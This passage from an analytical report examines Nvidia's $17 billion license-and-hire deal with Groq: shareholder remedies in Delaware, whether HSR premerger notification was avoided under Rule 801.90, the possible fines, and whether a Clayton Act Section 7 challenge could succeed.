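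Damages for the license would depend on what a better negotiation might have achieved. The Columbia case suggests how a court might calculate them and why a fair price isn't a complete defense. In an earlier lawsuit, the Court of Chancery found that the fair value of a Columbia share was $25.50. It later awarded shareholders $1 a share anyway, because it found that without the executives' disloyalty they would have received the $26 offer, which would have been worth $26.50 by closing. The Supreme Court threw out the award against TransCanada because of what the buyer knew, and didn't rule on the calculation.

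That $1 was about 4% of the price. The same percentage shortfall on Groq's $17 billion license fee would be about $670 million before tax, or about $200 million for a class that had owned 30% of the company. Even that much could be hard to collect, because directors can rarely pay much more than their insurance covers. Columbia's chief executive and finance chief settled for $79 million.

Disgorgement takes away a defendant's improper gain, even if shareholders can't prove that they lost the same amount. It fits the allegations about Ross's Nvidia stock. If a judge found that $50 million of an executive's award was really part of the price of Groq, the judge could take away that $50 million and leave the executive the rest as pay. RSUs complicate this because an executive who leaves Nvidia early may never receive some of the shares.

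Under a constructive trust, the court treats whoever holds a specific piece of property as holding it for the rightful owner, who can then claim it along with any increase in its value. The plaintiffs could ask for one over Nvidia shares that Ross has already received, or over the funds' warrants in Groq LLC. Globes reports that the plaintiffs want the court to cancel the benefits given to the funds as well as those given to the managers. But to take property from the funds, the plaintiffs would almost certainly have to make the funds defendants.

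Rescission, which would undo the deal, is no longer realistic for the license. Groq would have to return $17 billion that it has largely paid out to shareholders and in tax. The court can't order the engineers back to Groq, and they can't forget what they have built at Nvidia. Nvidia's LPX racks were already in production by August 2026, so canceling the license would also affect customers who had no part in the dispute. The court also couldn't cancel Nvidia's contract without bringing Nvidia into the case, because it isn't a defendant.

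The buyout would be easier to undo. Groq LLC could give former shareholders new stakes if they returned the cash they received for their old ones. The court would have to reduce those stakes to account for the $1 billion others have since invested, but it wouldn't need to involve Nvidia's products.

Rescissory damages are the cash equivalent of rescission. They are based on what the property is worth around the time of judgment, so they can be much larger than ordinary damages if the property has gained value. Suppose Groq paid an engineer $50,000 for a stake in the remaining business when the stake was worth $250,000. Ordinary damages would be $200,000. If the stake had risen to $500,000 by the time of judgment, rescissory damages would be $450,000.

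This could be a realistic remedy for the buyout if the judge found disloyalty, but it would be much harder to apply to the license. Any increase in the chip technology's value since December 2025 is partly due to Nvidia's own engineering, manufacturing and customers, and a judge would hesitate to make Groq's directors pay for growth that Groq might never have achieved.

### The stages ahead

The Clutter case took almost 20 months from complaint to dismissal. At that pace, Will would rule on a motion to dismiss in the Groq case around mid-2028, although the ruling could come sooner.

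She could dismiss the derivative claims because the plaintiffs no longer own any of Groq. That would leave the legal status of license-and-hire deals unsettled, and would show other companies that buying out minority stockholders can remove some of the most expensive claims. If she also dismissed the Section 271 claim because a non-exclusive license isn't a sale, companies could rely on that ruling when designing later deals.

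If the judge let the claims proceed, she would be deciding only that the plaintiffs could win if they proved their allegations. Her ruling would still matter to other startups, because shareholders could cite her reasoning in their own complaints, and directors would have more reason to hold a vote or hire an outside adviser. The defendants normally couldn't appeal until the case was over, but the plaintiffs could appeal a complete dismissal immediately. The Delaware Supreme Court might therefore consider the central question sooner if the plaintiffs lost at this stage.

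In discovery, each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiffs can also subpoena Nvidia even though it isn't a defendant. Private messages often matter a great deal in these cases. After Columbia signed its merger agreement, its finance chief texted a financial adviser, "do you think I can retire now?" In the Groq case, early drafts of the deal would probably be the most useful records. Discovery creates no precedent, but the evidence it produces often determines how much the defendants will pay to settle.

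Cases like this often settle after surviving a motion to dismiss. A settlement would need approval from Will, who would have to find it fair to the class but wouldn't need to decide whether the deal was a sale. Other boards and their insurers would learn roughly what such a claim costs but little about the law. The plaintiffs' lawyers may care about the principle too. According to Globes, they include Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has written about shareholders' rights.

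A trial would produce detailed findings about how the board behaved, and probably a ruling on whether the license and the hiring amounted to a sale. Other Chancery judges would usually follow such a ruling, but only a Delaware Supreme Court decision would bind them, and that could be years away. That court decided the Mindbody appeal more than five years after Vista bought the company, and the Columbia appeal almost nine years after that merger closed.

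## Whether the deal should have been notified to antitrust agencies

Nvidia and Groq closed their deal without notifying the US antitrust agencies, although the price was more than 130 times the threshold at which acquisitions normally have to be reported. They could do this because officials have long treated non-exclusive licenses and hiring as outside the notification law. The Justice Department has been investigating whether the companies structured the deal to avoid a review. It may well be able to prove that motive, but it would also have to show that Nvidia acquired something the law covers, which is harder. Even if it succeeded, the largest possible fine would be tiny compared with the price.

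### How notification works

Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act in 1976 because the government found it very hard to separate companies after they had merged. Fridman notes that before then, courts often took more than five years after a deal to order the buyer to sell what it had bought.

Under the Act, the buyer and seller in a large acquisition must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies must supply it and wait again, usually for another 30 days. The government can go to court during this time. If it doesn't, the companies may close, though the agencies can still sue later.

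The Act covers acquisitions of shares, assets and control of businesses that aren't corporations. From February 2025 the minimum deal size was $126.4 million, according to Covington's *FTC Increases HSR Filing Thresholds and Fees* (2025). Smaller companies could still be exempt if the deal was worth no more than $505.8 million. Above that amount the companies' size made no difference, according to a table in Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC's 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees*. Nvidia's $17 billion license fee was far above both figures, so whether the companies had to file depended only on whether Nvidia had acquired shares or assets.

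A company that buys a whole startup just for its engineers still has to file if the price is high enough, because the basic filing test doesn't depend on the buyer's reasons.

### Why Nvidia and Groq did not file

The FTC's Premerger Notification Office has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, however much the buyer pays for it. Hiring people isn't an acquisition under the notification rules, even if they are the company's most important employees. In a May 2026 article about the Groq deal, the law firm HSF Kramer gives these two positions as the reason there was no filing.

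An exclusive license can count as an acquisition. In joint guidelines from 2017, the agencies said they would treat a license that is non-exclusive in name as exclusive if the circumstances showed that it was exclusive in practice. HSF Kramer gives the example of a company that grants a license and then dissolves, leaving nobody else able to use the technology.

Groq did not dissolve, and *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*, a September 2026 article by Mogin Law in The National Law Review, lists the terms of Groq's license to Nvidia among the main unknowns. If those terms made the license exclusive in practice, the government would have a much simpler case, because it could argue that the license alone had to be reported.

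The FTC has expanded its notification requirements for licenses before. Drug companies sometimes license a patent to another company but keep a limited right to manufacture the drug for that company. These licenses used to be exempt from notification because they weren't fully exclusive. In 2013 the FTC made them reportable, for the drug industry only, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in 2015.

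The FTC could write a similar rule for AI companies, though it might have more trouble defending it. The appeals court had relied on a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. No such rule for chip companies existed when Nvidia and Groq signed.

### Rule 801.90 and the cases that define it

Rule 801.90 is meant to stop companies from disguising a deal to avoid filing. The agencies disregard any transaction or device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding" their obligations under the Act, and look at "the substance of the transaction" instead.

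The government therefore has to prove that the companies structured the deal to avoid notification, and then show that the Act covers the deal's substance. In a 2019 post, FTC staff warned that companies risk penalties if a restructured deal is in substance an acquisition. The agencies have used the rule only occasionally, and most cases have settled, so judges have said little about what it means.

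The first well-known cases, in 1988, involved investors who secretly built up stakes in listed companies. At the time, an investor had to file before holding more than $15 million of a company's shares. The filing would have alerted the company, so the investors had an investment bank buy some of the shares. Under a "put-call" arrangement, the bank could later make the investor buy the shares (the put), and the investor could make the bank sell them (the call).

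An investor who wanted $25 million of shares could buy $14 million and have the bank buy the other $11 million, so that neither reached the notification threshold. The FTC said that the bank was the investor's agent and that the investor therefore already held all $25 million. The government sued Wickes, First City Financial and Donald Trump. All three settled, and Trump agreed to pay $750,000.

Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership in the same way. In the fall of 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more shares. No partner held half or more of the partnership, so it had no parent company under the rules, and it was too new to have a balance sheet that could make it large enough to file. Beazer later filed for a takeover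 of Koppers and bought out its partners' shares on terms agreed beforehand. It paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992.

Toshiba was in financial trouble and needed to record the sale of Toshiba Medical Systems to Canon before its fiscal year ended on March 31, 2016, which left no time for an antitrust review. So it sold the subsidiary's few voting shares to a newly created holding company for a token sum, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options to take over the subsidiary later. Canon exercised the options that December, after the review.

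The government said Canon had really bought the business in March, because the holding company would gain or lose almost nothing if Toshiba Medical's value changed. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle, according to Mintz's *Canon and Toshiba Pay $5 Million for HSR Avoidance Scheme* (2019).

The newest case is closer to the Groq deal in one respect, because the companies negotiated two agreements together. In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, which was testing a heart valve, from Genesis MedTech. Edwards paid $115 million, plus later payments worth about $1.8 million, which was below the $119.5 million notification threshold. On the same day it agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. The government alleged that part of the investment was really payment for JC Medical, which would have taken the price over the threshold.

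Edwards had told another company that the deal needed no review because it was "below the threshold! Intentional", according to Mondaq's *FTC Secures $12 Million In Penalties For Alleged HSR Violation*. In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, though both denied breaking the law. The FTC called the total a record penalty for failing to file.

In November 2025, weeks before the Groq deal, the FTC wrote to lawyers for Novo Nordisk about the company's plan to pay $6 billion for shares in the obesity-drug developer Metsera before filing for a review. The FTC said the plan resembled Canon's and warned against "disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps". Pfizer bought Metsera instead.

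In all of these cases the buyer was acquiring shares in a company. The disputes were over who really held the shares, when the buyer got them, or how much it paid. Nvidia never got shares in Groq, so the government would have to apply the rule in a new way, by showing that a license and a round of hiring were together an acquisition of assets.

### Whether know-how is an asset

Fridman argues in the *University of Chicago Law Review* (2026) that license-and-hire deals can be acquisitions of assets. On this view, a buyer like Nvidia acquires the startup's know-how and business information. The employees aren't assets, but the know-how moves with them, and the large payment to the startup shows that the buyer is getting more than new recruits.

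Fridman's best evidence comes from divestiture orders, which require merging companies to sell part of their business to protect competition. These orders often list know-how, technical information and goodwill among the assets to be sold. An order in a US Foods case defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees, contractors, and representatives". Fridman reasons that if a company can be made to sell these things, another company can acquire them.

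Fridman argues that a company can sell its employees' knowledge even though they are free to take it elsewhere. Customers can leave too, yet the Justice Department treats an established customer base as something a company can sell. FTC staff also agreed in 1990 that the Act covered a purchase made up only of intangible assets, including trade secrets, know-how and goodwill.

That helps Fridman show that know-how can be an asset, but not that Nvidia acquired Groq's. In a divestiture or an ordinary sale, the seller hands over its rights to the know-how and normally stops using it. Groq kept its rights and licensed Nvidia to use the same technology. It lost the people who knew how to develop the chip further, but the notification office doesn't count hiring them as an acquisition. Fridman therefore has to argue that the license and the hiring, which are exempt separately, amount to an acquisition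 when combined, and the 1990 decision didn't involve that step.

The European Commission, Germany's Bundeskartellamt and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) each found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection could count as a merger under their laws. The German authority relied on the move of all the employees together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, but it had no power to act because Inflection did little business in Germany. The CMA said that a transfer of employees might sometimes be enough without a license. US judges don't have to follow these decisions, which apply differently worded laws, but the decisions show that treating a license-and-hire deal as a merger is workable.

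Fridman doesn't want agencies to review every license or every group of engineers that changes jobs, and proposes that they consider three things:

| Fridman's test | How it applies to Groq |
|---|---|
| How much did the buyer pay, whatever it called the payment? | $17 billion to the company and $3 billion in stock to employees |
| How much of the staff moved, and could those left behind still compete? | About 90% were due to move, by Axios's account; Groq no longer designs chips |
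| Did the buyer take over the startup's old business, and did the startup change direction? | Nvidia sells the new version of Groq's chip; Groq rents out computing power |

Counting every payment matters because companies can easily relabel them. Fridman points out that if only license fees counted, Microsoft could have assigned more of its payment to Inflection to the promise not to sue. Fridman also suggests setting a higher minimum price for notification of these deals than for ordinary acquisitions, so that routine licensing and hiring would stay exempt.

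The Groq deal fits all three tests at least as well as any of the earlier deals, but companies have to decide whether to file before a deal closes, when the tests would be hard to use. Nvidia and Groq could not have known exactly how many engineers would accept Nvidia's job offers, and Groq's change of direction became clear only in 2026. A workable rule would have to rely on what the companies planned, such as the number of offers and the budget for chip design at the remaining company.

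It would also be unfair to fine Nvidia for failing tests that nobody had adopted by December 2025. Fridman makes a good case for a new rule but a weaker case that the old rules already covered the deal.

### Whether real economic substance is a defense

HSF Kramer argues that Rule 801.90 is aimed at subterfuge. According to the firm, buyers in the older cases hid behind an agent, paid nearly everything before the review, or planned to rearrange the ownership afterwards. It sees none of this in the Groq deal. Nvidia got a license and new employees, as the contracts said it would, and Groq stayed in business with the right to license its technology to others.

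The firm also points out that companies may lawfully arrange a deal to avoid having to file. Two companies that deliberately set a price just below the threshold haven't broken the rule, because the buyer really did pay less. On this reasoning, the problem was the $25 million that allegedly made up the difference, not Edwards's message about staying below the threshold.

HSF Kramer compares this freedom with a taxpayer's right to keep taxes low, which Judge Learned Hand defended in 1934. Hand still ruled against the taxpayer in that case because the reorganization at issue had no economic substance. The comparison therefore fits the firm's view that whether a deal is safe depends on whether it has real substance.

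The Edwards settlement, which came two months after the article, makes that view harder to defend. Edwards made a real investment in Genesis, for which it paid $25 million and was to receive non-voting securities. The government still treated part of the money as payment for something else because the companies had negotiated the two agreements together. Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026) advises companies to check whether licenses and other side agreements must be counted with an acquisition.

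But Edwards had undoubtedly bought a company, and the only dispute was over the price. Adding Nvidia's license fee to the employees' stock gives a larger total but doesn't make either one an asset. The settlement therefore helps the government treat the license and the hiring as one deal, but it doesn't show that the deal was an acquisition, and no court ruled on the argument.

### What the structure gained

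FTC staff have suggested a simpler way to decide whether companies had the forbidden purpose, which is to ask whether the benefit that led them to choose a structure comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. If it does, the structure is an avoidance device, even if the companies had an honest business reason to hurry. Toshiba badly needed money by March 31, but it could get the money by then only because Canon hadn't waited for a review. If companies choose a structure for an unrelated tax benefit and the structure happens to need no filing, there is no violation.

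In 2020 the staff rephrased the question as whether the companies would have chosen the same form if they hadn't had to file and wait. For Groq, it makes sense to compare the license with the closest alternative, an asset purchase in which Nvidia would have bought the chip designs and patents and hired the same engineers. That purchase would have needed a filing.

| Possible reason for the license | Could an asset purchase have provided it? |
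|---|---|
| Closing on the day of the announcement | No, because of the waiting period |
| No risk that the government would block the deal before closing | No |
| Leaving the cloud business and most debts with Groq | Yes |
| Choosing which employees to hire | Yes |
| Tax deductions for Nvidia | Yes |
| Letting Groq go on using its designs | Yes, if Nvidia licensed them back |
| No shareholder vote | Probably not, if the designs were substantially all of Groq's assets |

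Most of the ordinary business reasons for a license-and-hire deal would therefore have applied to an asset purchase too. The main remaining reasons are speed and avoiding an advance review, which are the benefits the FTC staff had in mind. Avoiding a shareholder vote is another possible reason, but Groq's directors would probably not want to cite it while they are being sued for not holding a vote.

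Nvidia could still have had other reasons for choosing a non-exclusive license. It may not have cared about owning the patents, and Groq may have wanted to keep them to attract new investors. Early drafts of the deal would help show whether this was the case. If the companies first discussed a purchase or an exclusive license and switched to a non-exclusive one after antitrust lawyers became involved, the government would have strong evidence that the purpose was to avoid a filing. If Nvidia asked for a non-exclusive license from the beginning and its staff never discussed a filing, the government's case would be much weaker.

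In the Delaware lawsuit, one of the best explanations Groq's directors have for choosing the license is that it got shareholders $17 billion quickly, without the risk that the government would stop the deal. That explanation would help show that they acted reasonably, but it would also come close to admitting that the benefit came from not notifying the antitrust agencies.

Even if the government proved the purpose, a court would still have to decide what the deal was in substance. The government could point out that Nvidia recorded it in its accounts as the purchase of a business. In a 1960 case about Columbia Pictures, a federal court said that "acquire" and "assets" in the main US merger law have a broad, practical meaning, and that bookkeeping is relevant but not conclusive. A judge might find that Nvidia had in substance bought Groq's chip business. But Nvidia could reply that it followed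 the notification office's long-standing position on each part of the deal, and a judge might hesitate to penalize it for that.

The office tells companies whether a particular kind of deal needs a filing, but since 2015 it has referred questions about Rule 801.90 to the FTC's compliance staff instead of advising on them. Its view that a non-exclusive license isn't an asset therefore doesn't settle whether a company used such a license to avoid a filing.

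### The investigation and the senators' letters

The New York Times reported on September 9, 2026, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny of the deal. According to two people with knowledge of the inquiry, the department had opened it shortly after the deal was announced in December and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. They said the department might fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't require it to undo the deal. They added that the department had not reached a conclusion and might find no wrongdoing.

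The mention of a fine suggests the investigation is at least partly about the failure to file, because the government can seek civil fines under the HSR Act. In a case about harm to competition, it would normally ask a judge to block a deal or break it up.

Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, called the Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and said the law protects the rights of inventors and workers to pursue their dreams. He defended the engineers' freedom to change jobs, which nobody has challenged, but didn't explain why Nvidia took a license instead of buying the technology.

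Months earlier, on February 4, 2026, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden had asked the heads of the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division to investigate the Groq deal and five similar ones, which they said "function as de facto mergers". The Times reported that the Groq inquiry began soon after the December announcement, so the letter may not have prompted it.

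On March 19, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Jensen Huang. In the letter, which Senator Warren's office published, they quoted Rule 801.90 and asked why Nvidia didn't buy Groq and whether it chose the deal's structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also asked what percentage of Groq's staff Nvidia was hiring, who would own the rights to the chip, and whether other companies could still license it. The answers would be strong evidence of whether the license was exclusive in practice. Nvidia doesn't have to answer a letter from two senators, but the Justice Department can compel it to respond.

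In their letter, the senators overstate the deal when they say it gave Nvidia "all of Groq's assets", a phrase from CNBC's first report. They have a stronger argument that the engineers' departure made a license from Groq worth less to other companies.

Officials at both agencies have also criticized license-and-hire deals in general. In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg that the agency had begun to examine whether companies were structuring these deals to avoid review. In March, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, called them a "red flag".

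A senior FTC staff member went further the next day and said the deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets under antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). The agency's top antitrust official has said the deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Law360's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*.

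These remarks are in tension with the notification office's position that neither part of the deal needs a filing. The agencies could reconcile the two by saying that the parts together require a filing even though each is exempt alone. But the speeches didn't change the rules, and Nvidia signed before any of these officials had spoken, so it had less warning than companies that make such deals now.

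### The largest possible fine

A company that fails to file owes up to $53,088 for each day it is in violation. The government normally raises this maximum for inflation each January but did not in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown had prevented officials from publishing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation.

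If Nvidia should have filed before closing on December 24, 2025, it had been in violation for 346 days by December 5, 2026:

346 days × $53,088 = $18.4 million

That is about 0.09% of the $20 billion price. In early 2026, Nvidia's operations generated that much cash about every 50 minutes. If the violation lasted five years, the maximum penalty would be about $97 million, or less than 0.5% of the price. The government could seek the same amount from Groq, since sellers have to file too.

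Companies that settle usually pay less than the maximum. The government filed its complaint almost two years after Edwards bought JC Medical, so the maximum fine would be about $38 million at the current rate. Edwards paid roughly a quarter of that. If Nvidia paid the same share of its maximum fine, it would pay a little under $5 million.

Fines of this size can't do much to discourage a large deal. If a review had delayed Nvidia's $17 billion payment by six months, Groq and its shareholders would have lost about $425 million in interest at a 5% rate, although Nvidia would have earned interest on the money in the meantime. The maximum fine for six months is $9.7 million for each company. The daily rate is the same for every deal, so it matters much more in a $130 million acquisition than in a $20 billion one.

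A settlement could impose other conditions that matter more. For five years, Edwards has to give the FTC 30 days' notice before buying any stake in a company with a competing heart valve. A similar condition for Nvidia would have to cover licenses and group hiring as well as share purchases, or it wouldn't apply to another deal like this one. The FTC also argued in court that Edwards's failure to file was an implied admission that its other planned purchase raised antitrust concerns. Arnold & Porter concludes that avoiding a review can increase a company's legal risk.

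### New officials and possible new rules

The Antitrust Division has had three heads since the Groq deal. Gail Slater left in February 2026 amid reports of clashes with the White House over merger enforcement. Assefi was acting head in March, and by November Adam Candeub was running the division, though the Senate had not yet confirmed him, according to The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. A new head could take a different view of a case that depends on an untested reading of the rules.

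Democrats also won control of Congress in November. They can't order the department to bring a case, but once the new Congress meets they can hold hearings and demand documents, which would add pressure to answer the senators' questions.

A federal judge in Texas threw out a longer notification form that the FTC had adopted in 2024. The government's appeal is on hold until December 31 while the agencies consider public comments and decide what to do about the form. A longer form would not affect a deal like Groq's, because companies fill it in only if they have to file. To review such deals in advance, the FTC would need to change which transactions are reportable, as it did for drug patents in 2013. It could do that without proving that Nvidia broke the existing rules.

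## Whether the deal can be challenged for harming competition

US enforcers can sue over the Groq deal under Section 7 of the Clayton Act even if Nvidia never had to notify them of it. Section 7 bans acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. The government could plausibly argue that Nvidia removed a growing rival, because Groq stopped designing chips after its engineers left. But Groq was tiny compared with Nvidia, other rivals remain, and Nvidia had a new version of Groq's chip in full production within eight months.

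### What the government would have to prove

*The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a federal investigation into whether Nvidia avoided a review. A Section 7 case would instead concern the deal's effect on competition. The government has no fixed deadline for such a suit, so it could come much later. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over General Motors shares that du Pont had bought about 30 years before the government sued.

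State attorneys general can also sue under Section 7. In September 2026 the National Association of Attorneys General published an article, *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework*, on how the law might apply to license-and-hire deals. Because the statute bans acquisitions that "may" lessen competition, judges have to predict a deal's effects. The Supreme Court said in *Brown Shoe* (1962) that Congress was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties", so the government doesn't have to wait until prices rise.

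Judges usually make this prediction in three steps, set out in a 1990 case about the equipment maker Baker Hughes. The government first defines a market and shows that the deal would make it highly concentrated. The defendants can then offer evidence that the market shares are misleading, and they need more of it if the government's figures are strong. If they succeed, the government has to prove probable harm with other evidence.

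Market shares can overstate or understate a company's ability to compete. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because the acquired company had already committed or used up most of its reserves, so its past sales overstated how well it could compete. The attorneys general's article suggests that a startup's small sales can understate its strength, because its engineers and technology may be about to make it a serious competitor.

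### Whether Nvidia acquired assets

Section 7 covers only acquisitions, so the government would face much the same argument as it would over notification. At an American Bar Association panel in May 2026, Ryan Quillian, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, said Section 7 would be hard to apply to these deals because the buyer often gets no shares, assets or exclusive license. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) summarizes the discussion.

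The government would have slightly more room to argue that the license is an asset under Section 7 than under the HSR Act. Companies can rely on the notification office's view that a non-exclusive license isn't an asset when deciding whether to file, but that view doesn't bind a judge applying Section 7. In Columbia Pictures, a Section 7 case about a license, the court interpreted "assets" broadly, though that license was exclusive.

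The director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition has suggested treating people as assets for notification purposes. Quillian objected that the Clayton Act says human labor is not a commodity. The government would do better to follow Fridman and argue that Nvidia acquired Groq's know-how and the right to use it.

Nvidia's planned investment in Groq could give the government another basis for a challenge, because an ownership stake fits within Section 7 much more easily than a license does. But a stake in a cloud company that buys Nvidia's hardware did not cause Groq's exit from chip design, so a case about the investment alone would miss most of the alleged harm.

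### Which market, and how large Groq was in it

Economists often define a market by imagining that one company sells every product in it. The market is wide enough if that company could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to other products, the market has to include those products too. So if a sole seller of GPUs couldn't profitably raise prices because too many customers would switch to Groq's LPUs, the two chips belong in the same market.

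Before the deal, Groq was selling its chips as a substitute for Nvidia's GPUs. *AI chip startup Groq raises $750 million at a $6.9 billion valuation* (Çıtak, 2025), which covered Groq's September 2025 funding round, described its product as an alternative to those GPUs for inference. Nvidia now says the LPU "complements" its GPUs. That would help Nvidia, because a deal between makers of complementary products usually causes less concern than one between rivals. But the claim is about a product that Nvidia designed after the deal to work alongside its GPUs, so it is weak evidence of what customers could have done with Groq's chips before.

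Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put Nvidia's share of high-end data-center GPUs at roughly 90%. They accept that inference is more competitive than training, and they give no share for Groq. Under the agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, a deal is presumed to be harmful if the combined company has more than 30% of the market and the deal raises a concentration index by more than 100 points. The index adds up the squares of all the companies' shares, so combining two companies raises it by twice the product of their shares. If Nvidia had 90%, even a very small rival would be enough:

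2 × 90 × 0.56 = 100.8

Groq's market share was probably below 0.56%. Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year was about $216 billion. If that was 90% of the market, the whole market was worth $240 billion, and a 0.56% share would be about $1.3 billion a year. Groq's cloud service had a little over $40 million in revenue in 2025. Groq also sold chip systems and had reportedly been aiming for $500 million in total revenue, but even at that level the deal would have raised the index by fewer than 40 points. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure includes training chips and other products.

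A narrower market, such as chips for very fast inference, would make Groq look more important but could make Nvidia look less dominant, since Groq argued that GPUs were poorly suited to that work. If Nvidia barely competed there, the government might have to show that Nvidia would have entered with its own chip, which can be difficult. In 2023 a federal judge refused to block Meta's purchase of a virtual-reality fitness company because the FTC hadn't shown that Meta would probably have built its own fitness app.

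The government would therefore have to rely more on evidence that Groq was becoming a threat than on market shares. The Fifth Circuit appeals court accepted a similar approach in 2023, when it upheld the FTC's definition of a market for early cancer tests in the case over Illumina's acquisition of the test maker Grail. Only one company had started selling such a test, but others were already competing to develop them.

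### Whether Groq was a threat to Nvidia

Groq's valuation more than doubled in about a year before the deal, and OpenAI was reportedly considering its chips for some inference work. Warren and Blumenthal cite a Reuters report that the deal "shut down" OpenAI's talks with Groq. OpenAI later agreed to use three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. This is the best public evidence that Groq and Nvidia competed directly, because a very large customer was looking for an alternative to Nvidia and ended up buying more from it.

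The senators' evidence about OpenAI isn't conclusive. OpenAI might never have signed with Groq, and in January 2026 it agreed to buy computing power from Cerebras, another maker of fast inference chips, in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. The senators' other evidence is weaker because it comes from Groq and one of its investors. The investor claimed that Groq's chips were much faster and cheaper than Nvidia's, and Groq claimed that they used up to ten times less energy.

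The price Nvidia paid could also be evidence that it feared Groq. If competition from Groq had forced Nvidia to cut its prices by 1%, Nvidia would have lost about $2.2 billion a year on $216 billion of sales. By preventing that loss, Nvidia would have recovered the $20 billion in about nine years, ignoring interest. But Nvidia could have paid the same amount because it expected to sell a lot of LPUs. Its internal forecasts would help show which reason mattered more.

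Executives' messages were important in the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The complaint quoted Mark Zuckerberg as writing that "what we're really buying is time" and that startups are companies "you can often acquire". A similar message about Groq from an Nvidia executive would help the government more than any estimate of market share.

### How hiring a team can remove a rival

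The attorneys general's article distinguishes between a company's legal existence and its ability to compete. A startup may survive a license-and-hire deal and keep its patents but lose the people who were going to build its next product. According to the article, judges could look at the startup's plans, financing and reputation with customers to see where it was heading, and then at whether it kept enough people, technology and money to continue.

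On that test, Groq was clearly heading toward further chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's current LPU appears to be the next-generation chip that Groq announced in August 2023. Groq also had the money to continue, having raised $750 million shortly before the deal. After the deal, it still had its designs and plenty of cash, but it no longer had the engineers and gave up designing chips.

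Groq's right to license its designs to other chipmakers doesn't solve this problem, because Nvidia now makes the improvements. The article doesn't say that the deal broke the law, and it acknowledges that licensing and hiring can help a technology reach the market.

Pittock goes further in ProMarket, arguing that in some AI companies the team is the competitor, so hiring all of it can have the same effect as buying a rival, even though each employment contract looks ordinary. Antitrust law normally treats employees as something a company buys in order to compete, like steel or electricity, and assumes that bidding for them is healthy.

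This argument was written with AI models in mind, and a small research group building those can rent most of the other things it needs. The argument fits a chip company a little less well, because Groq also needed a factory to make its chips, software that customers would trust, and data centers (which it has kept). Still, Groq's decision to stop designing chips suggests that these weren't much use for designing chips without the team.

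### The case for leaving these deals alone

The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group generally skeptical of expanding antitrust enforcement, argues that current law rightly leaves most of these deals alone. *Acquihires and Antitrust*, which the center published on Truth on the Market, argues that the effects of moving talent are too temporary for Section 7, since workers can leave again, and too speculative for the Sherman Act. It also says the deals give founders and investors a way to cash out. A companion Truth on the Market article, *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*, accepts that such a deal could harm competition but says regulators should judge it by the usual merger rules.

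Wright makes a similar argument about "talent hoarding", the worry that large companies hire scarce experts to keep them from rivals. In Competition on the Merits, he says economic models of hoarding mainly show that a worker might have been more productive elsewhere, which isn't a loss of competition. The models also assume that the buyer finds the talent before anyone else. Wright finds that implausible for talent worth billions of dollars, and asks why an excluded rival couldn't make a better offer.

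Rivals knew about Groq, but they couldn't outbid Nvidia for the whole team unless they knew it was available. The Delaware plaintiffs allege that Groq's board did not meaningfully search for other buyers before it signed. Rivals could approach the engineers individually afterward, but by then each would have had Nvidia stock to lose by leaving.

Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School told the bar association panel that acqui-hired employees are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than direct hires. That would make a modest difference to how many Groq engineers stay at Nvidia. If 12% of direct hires left each year, 15% of acqui-hired staff would. After three years, about 123 of 200 Groq engineers would still be at Nvidia, compared with about 136 at the lower rate. As Pittock points out, people who leave one at a time don't re-create the company they came from or its plans.

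A stronger defense is that Nvidia can do more with the technology than Groq could. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Android, which had fewer than ten employees and was close to shutting down when Google bought it. Laura-Lucia Richter of Google, which has made several license-and-hire deals, told the panel that startups may lack the money to compete alone. Lack of money was less of a problem for Groq than for Android, although Groq's cloud business was losing money.

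### What has happened since the deal

Nvidia has used the technology it licensed, announcing its first Groq-based product on March 16, 2026, less than three months after the deal. The LPX rack was in full production by August. According to Nvidia, the system generated 3,400 tokens (small pieces of text) a second in a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The test used one fairly small model, Gemma 4 31B. Nvidia expects the cloud company Nebius to be the first to offer the racks.

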